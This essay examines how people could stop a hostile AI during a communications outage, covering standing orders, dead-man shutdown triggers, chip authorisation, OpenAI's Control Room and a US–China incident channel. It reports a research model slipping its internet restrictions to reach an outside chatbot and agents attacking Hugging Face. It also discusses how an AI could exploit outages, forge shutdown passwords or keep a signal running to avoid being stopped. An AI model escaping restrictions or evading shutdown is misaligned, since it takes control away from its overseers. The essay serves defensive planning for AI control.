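Each new British prime minister writes four identical letters, one for each of the country's nuclear-armed submarines. These "letters of last resort" tell the submarine's commander what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the British government. The options reportedly include retaliating, holding fire, joining an ally's forces and leaving the choice to the commander. The crew doesn't need a code from London to fire, so an enemy who cut every link to the submarine still could not be sure of preventing retaliation.

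The main risk is that the commander could mistake a broken receiver for the loss of the government, because both produce silence. Commanders therefore make several checks. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. The letter may also not suit the war that happens, because the prime minister wrote it without knowing how that war would start.

A standing order for data centres might require managers to disconnect certain machines if they receive a confirmed alert and then can't reach the developer or the government for six hours. If every manager has the same order, each has good reason to expect the others to act. The order could save time even if the phones work. In the earlier example, people have a six-day window and need five days to respond. If one of those five days would have been spent deciding what to do, a standing order cuts the response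 to four days. The AI would then need to cause a net delay of more than two days, instead of more than one, to stop people from responding in time.

But managers can only follow an order if they can check its conditions. "Disconnect if a hostile AI has escaped" would be useless to a manager who can't tell whether one has escaped. Somani and colleagues found no agreed thresholds for declaring such an emergency, so nobody could yet write a precise order that all developers would accept.

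### Authority for people on the spot

In 1957 President Eisenhower approved a policy that let a few senior American commanders use nuclear weapons without his specific order if an attack left no time to reach him. When John F. Kennedy took office in 1961, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a commander facing a large Soviet military action might start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he couldn't reach the president, even if the only cause was a fault on the telephone line.

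Something similar nearly happened on the Soviet side during the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to make the submarine B-59 surface. The United States had told Moscow what these signals meant, but the crew apparently never got the message. One officer on board later recalled that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo. By his account, a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm the captain. Accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing and what authority he had to do so.

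Delegating a shutdown is less dangerous, because people can usually restart a data centre they switched off by mistake. A better comparison may be the grounding of American air traffic on 11 September 2001. Ben Sliney was on his first day as national operations manager at the US air traffic command centre when he ordered every aircraft to land, without waiting for his superiors to approve. About 4,500 planes landed safely. By contrast, the vice-president's authorisation to shoot down hijacked planes reached the air defence commanders after the last of those planes had crashed, and they didn't pass it on to their pilots. Sliney had working telephones and radios, though, so his case supports delegation but doesn't show how well it works in an outage.

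A night manager with the authority to disconnect an AI would also need to know that the company would not punish an honest mistake. But each manager would see only one building, so a forged alert might persuade some of them to switch off systems that people were using to fight the AI. Companies could require two people to agree, and limit managers to reversible steps.

### Shutdown on silence

Many trains have a pedal that the driver has to keep pressing. If the driver collapses, the pedal comes up and the train brakes. Engineers could apply the same principle to an AI. People would send a coded signal at regular intervals to equipment that the AI does not control. If no valid signal arrived for a set time, the equipment would cut off the AI's power or computing. For example, a data centre might go offline unless someone entered a new password every week.

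An AI finishing its work inside one data centre might lose almost no time when communications fail. But if its machines are set in advance to stop after six hours without communication, it would lose nine and three-quarter days in a ten-day outage. An AI that depended on those machines would have a strong reason to keep the network running.

It is hard to choose how long to wait. Suppose ordinary outages cut off a data centre for more than six hours twice a year, and for more than 24 hours once every five years (these numbers are invented).

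| Time without contact before shutdown | False shutdowns | Longest the AI can run after losing contact |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 2 a year | 6 hours |
| 24 hours | 1 in 5 years | 24 hours |

The longer trigger avoids nine false shutdowns in five years but gives an attacker 18 more hours. The better choice depends mostly on what a false shutdown costs. If each costs $10 million, the six-hour trigger costs an extra $18 million a year. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack in which those 18 hours decide the outcome. The six-hour trigger is then worth having if losing would cause more than $180 billion of damage, and an AI takeover would presumably cause far more. If each false shutdown costs $1 billion, the damage has to exceed $18 trillion. A takeover could still be worse, but the 1 in 10,000 figure is a guess, and few governments would shut down hospitals about twice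 a year based on a guess.

False shutdowns will do more harm as people come to rely on AI. If an AI only helps researchers write software, a false shutdown wastes part of a working day. If it schedules operations, balances the electricity grid or directs air defences, a false shutdown can kill people. The staff who used to do that work by hand may have left. In May 2021 Ireland's health service switched off all its computer systems to contain a ransomware attack. Hospitals went back to paper and cancelled many appointments, and full recovery took about four months. An enemy could also disable an army's AI by jamming the signal.

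Accidental losses of contact also tend to happen together. A storm that cut off one hospital's AI would probably cut off others nearby, on a day when many people were injured. Operators could reduce the harm by shutting the AI down in stages. After six hours without contact, it might lose internet access and the ability to start new tasks. It would stop completely only after 24 hours.

Who sends the signal also matters. If a server sends it automatically, the AI could disconnect the people organising a response and leave the signal running. If a person has to send it, an outage that isolates that person will eventually stop the AI. But with a weekly password, the AI might have almost seven days left when the outage began, longer than the six-day window. An AI that could steal or forge the password would not have to stop, and copies on machines outside the arrangement would keep running too.

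One proposal would cover more of those machines by building the check into the chips. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested in 2024 that advanced AI chips should run only with a valid authorisation. It said existing versions of the technology would need hardening and countries would have to coordinate to put it in every cutting-edge chip. A stolen chip would stop working when its authorisation ran out. But to help against an attack lasting days, authorisations would have to expire within days, and every data centre in the world would then depend on a regular supply of new ones.

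A loss of communications can also trigger an attack, as with the Soviet Union's Perimeter system. Dubber and Lazar warn that countries may want a "cyber dead hand", an AI agent that would retaliate through computer networks if its government was destroyed or cut off. They think this would appeal most to smaller countries that can't afford nuclear weapons. Such an agent would probably attack electricity, fuel and water supplies. If several countries had one, a hostile AI that caused a wide outage might also set off a cyberwar.

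### OpenAI's shutdown system

OpenAI told members of Congress in a letter of 2 September 2026 that it was developing automated systems to shut down AI activity, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’*. Axios reported that OpenAI was aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

Until then, OpenAI was relying on a standing order, which it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. When the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default for an outage, because staff who can't reach the right expert should still pause.

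A plan made in advance did not work smoothly in September, when a research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as staff expected, and they were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. If the alert was of the most serious kind, they should have paused the run within half an hour. The plan failed even though communications were working, because staff were waiting for an automatic stop.

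On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, the nearest thing to shutdown on silence that any AI company has publicly described in detail. Each research job gets an identification number. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. If staff or a monitoring system have stopped the job, the software rejects the request, and the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reported that if Control Room fails, the software rejects every request. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this rule already applied to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

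By December, OpenAI had at least partly achieved its aim, since a monitoring system can now order a shutdown without waiting for a person. The shutdown also doesn't depend on the job obeying an instruction to stop, because the job gets no more output from the model. That would probably have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, as they still ran on OpenAI's machines.

Control Room would do less in a national outage. It stops models when the software running them loses contact with Control Room, so if OpenAI's staff were all cut off but its servers could still reach one another, jobs would continue unless the monitor intervened. It also covers only research. Raj reported that OpenAI considers the need greatest there and has other tools for taking down its public services. Copies of the models running on someone else's machines would not need Control Room's permission.

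The 35 seconds start only after a person or monitoring system decides to stop the job. In the Hugging Face case, people lost days before that point. Monitoring systems can also miss attacks. Axios reported that when Anthropic, a rival developer, tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, half went undetected in all ten trials and only eight were caught every time. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room or figures on how often it has stopped a job or raised a false alarm.

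### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), they would also hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next due by November. The announcement gave no date for the channel to open. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek technology outlet InfoCom, noted that the announcement also left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

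On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as something the two countries planned to set up, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in China later that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that the channel was open.

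A working channel would be valuable if, as in RAND's exercise, Washington needed China's help but suspected it of the attack. But each government would still have to learn of an incident before it could report one. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, argued in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need its own rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and probably assign technical staff to do it. A fast line to Beijing would save little time if OpenAI took as long to tell Washington about an incident as it took to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

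### What the law requires

A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also publish how they would respond to such incidents. The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Under its voluntary code of practice, they have two days to report an incident that has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

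California's ordinary 15-day deadline is longer than both the six-day and 14-day windows in the earlier examples, so a company could meet it and still report an AI after the AI was already safe from people. The 24-hour rule is much more useful, but it applies only once the company recognises the danger.

Congress is considering a more direct duty. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced on 23 July, would require developers to keep the ability to slow or stop their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it after consulting other officials, and a company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. On 26 November the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its main sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it by the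 end of the year. He will join the House leadership in January, when his party takes control of both chambers. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government makes the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

As drafted, the bill would probably not have covered the incident that prompted it, the attack on Hugging Face. The bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but the attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The bill also allows 15 days for reporting an incident. A shutdown order from Washington has to reach the company, so the power to order a shutdown would be least dependable in an outage. Congress could add a standing order for that situation, for example that a developer must pause certain systems if it has reported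 an emergency and then can't reach the department.

### Spare phones, hotlines and manual controls

Giving AI companies satellite phones or other out-of-band channels would probably be the most cost-effective way to shorten a response. If the companies also had a standing order, one short message might be enough to start the whole plan. No AI company has publicly described an exercise in which its staff had to stop a model without their usual phones and email.

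A hotline between states would matter most if the AI had spread abroad. The line between Washington and Moscow is a good model in one respect, because operators at both ends test it every hour and would quickly find a fault. The channel with China doesn't exist yet, and it will need its own equipment to work when ordinary networks fail.

Dubber and Lazar want governments to invest in non-digital backups for infrastructure to limit the damage from a rogue AI weapon. These backups would not directly shorten a communications outage, since a hand-operated switch at a power station carries no messages. But if hospitals and power companies can manage without computers for a few days, ministers have less to fear from ordering a shutdown and may order it sooner. False shutdowns would also do less harm, so governments could accept a shorter trigger.

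Manual controls have the best record in a real attack. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They also flooded a power company's call centre with automated calls, so customers had trouble reporting the failure. Technicians restored service within about six hours by driving to the substations and switching the power back on by hand. This worked because the equipment still had manual controls and the technicians knew how to use them. A power company that replaced both the controls and the technicians with AI would lose that option.

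| Measure | What it could shorten | Has anyone exercised it? |
|---|---|---|
| Standing order to pause an AI | The decision | OpenAI's failed to work smoothly in September 2026 |
| Control Room | Carrying out the decision | In use, but with no published independent tests |
| Out-of-band channels at AI companies | The delay from an outage | No public exercise |
| US–China incident channel | Sharing evidence and agreeing on action | Apparently not yet open |
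| Manual controls for infrastructure | Hesitation over a shutdown, and recovery afterwards | Yes, in Ukraine's power cuts of 2015 |

Everyone in RAND's exercise could talk freely. A better test of these measures would send a developer, a cloud company and two governments an alarm about an AI, then cut off their phones and email for a day.
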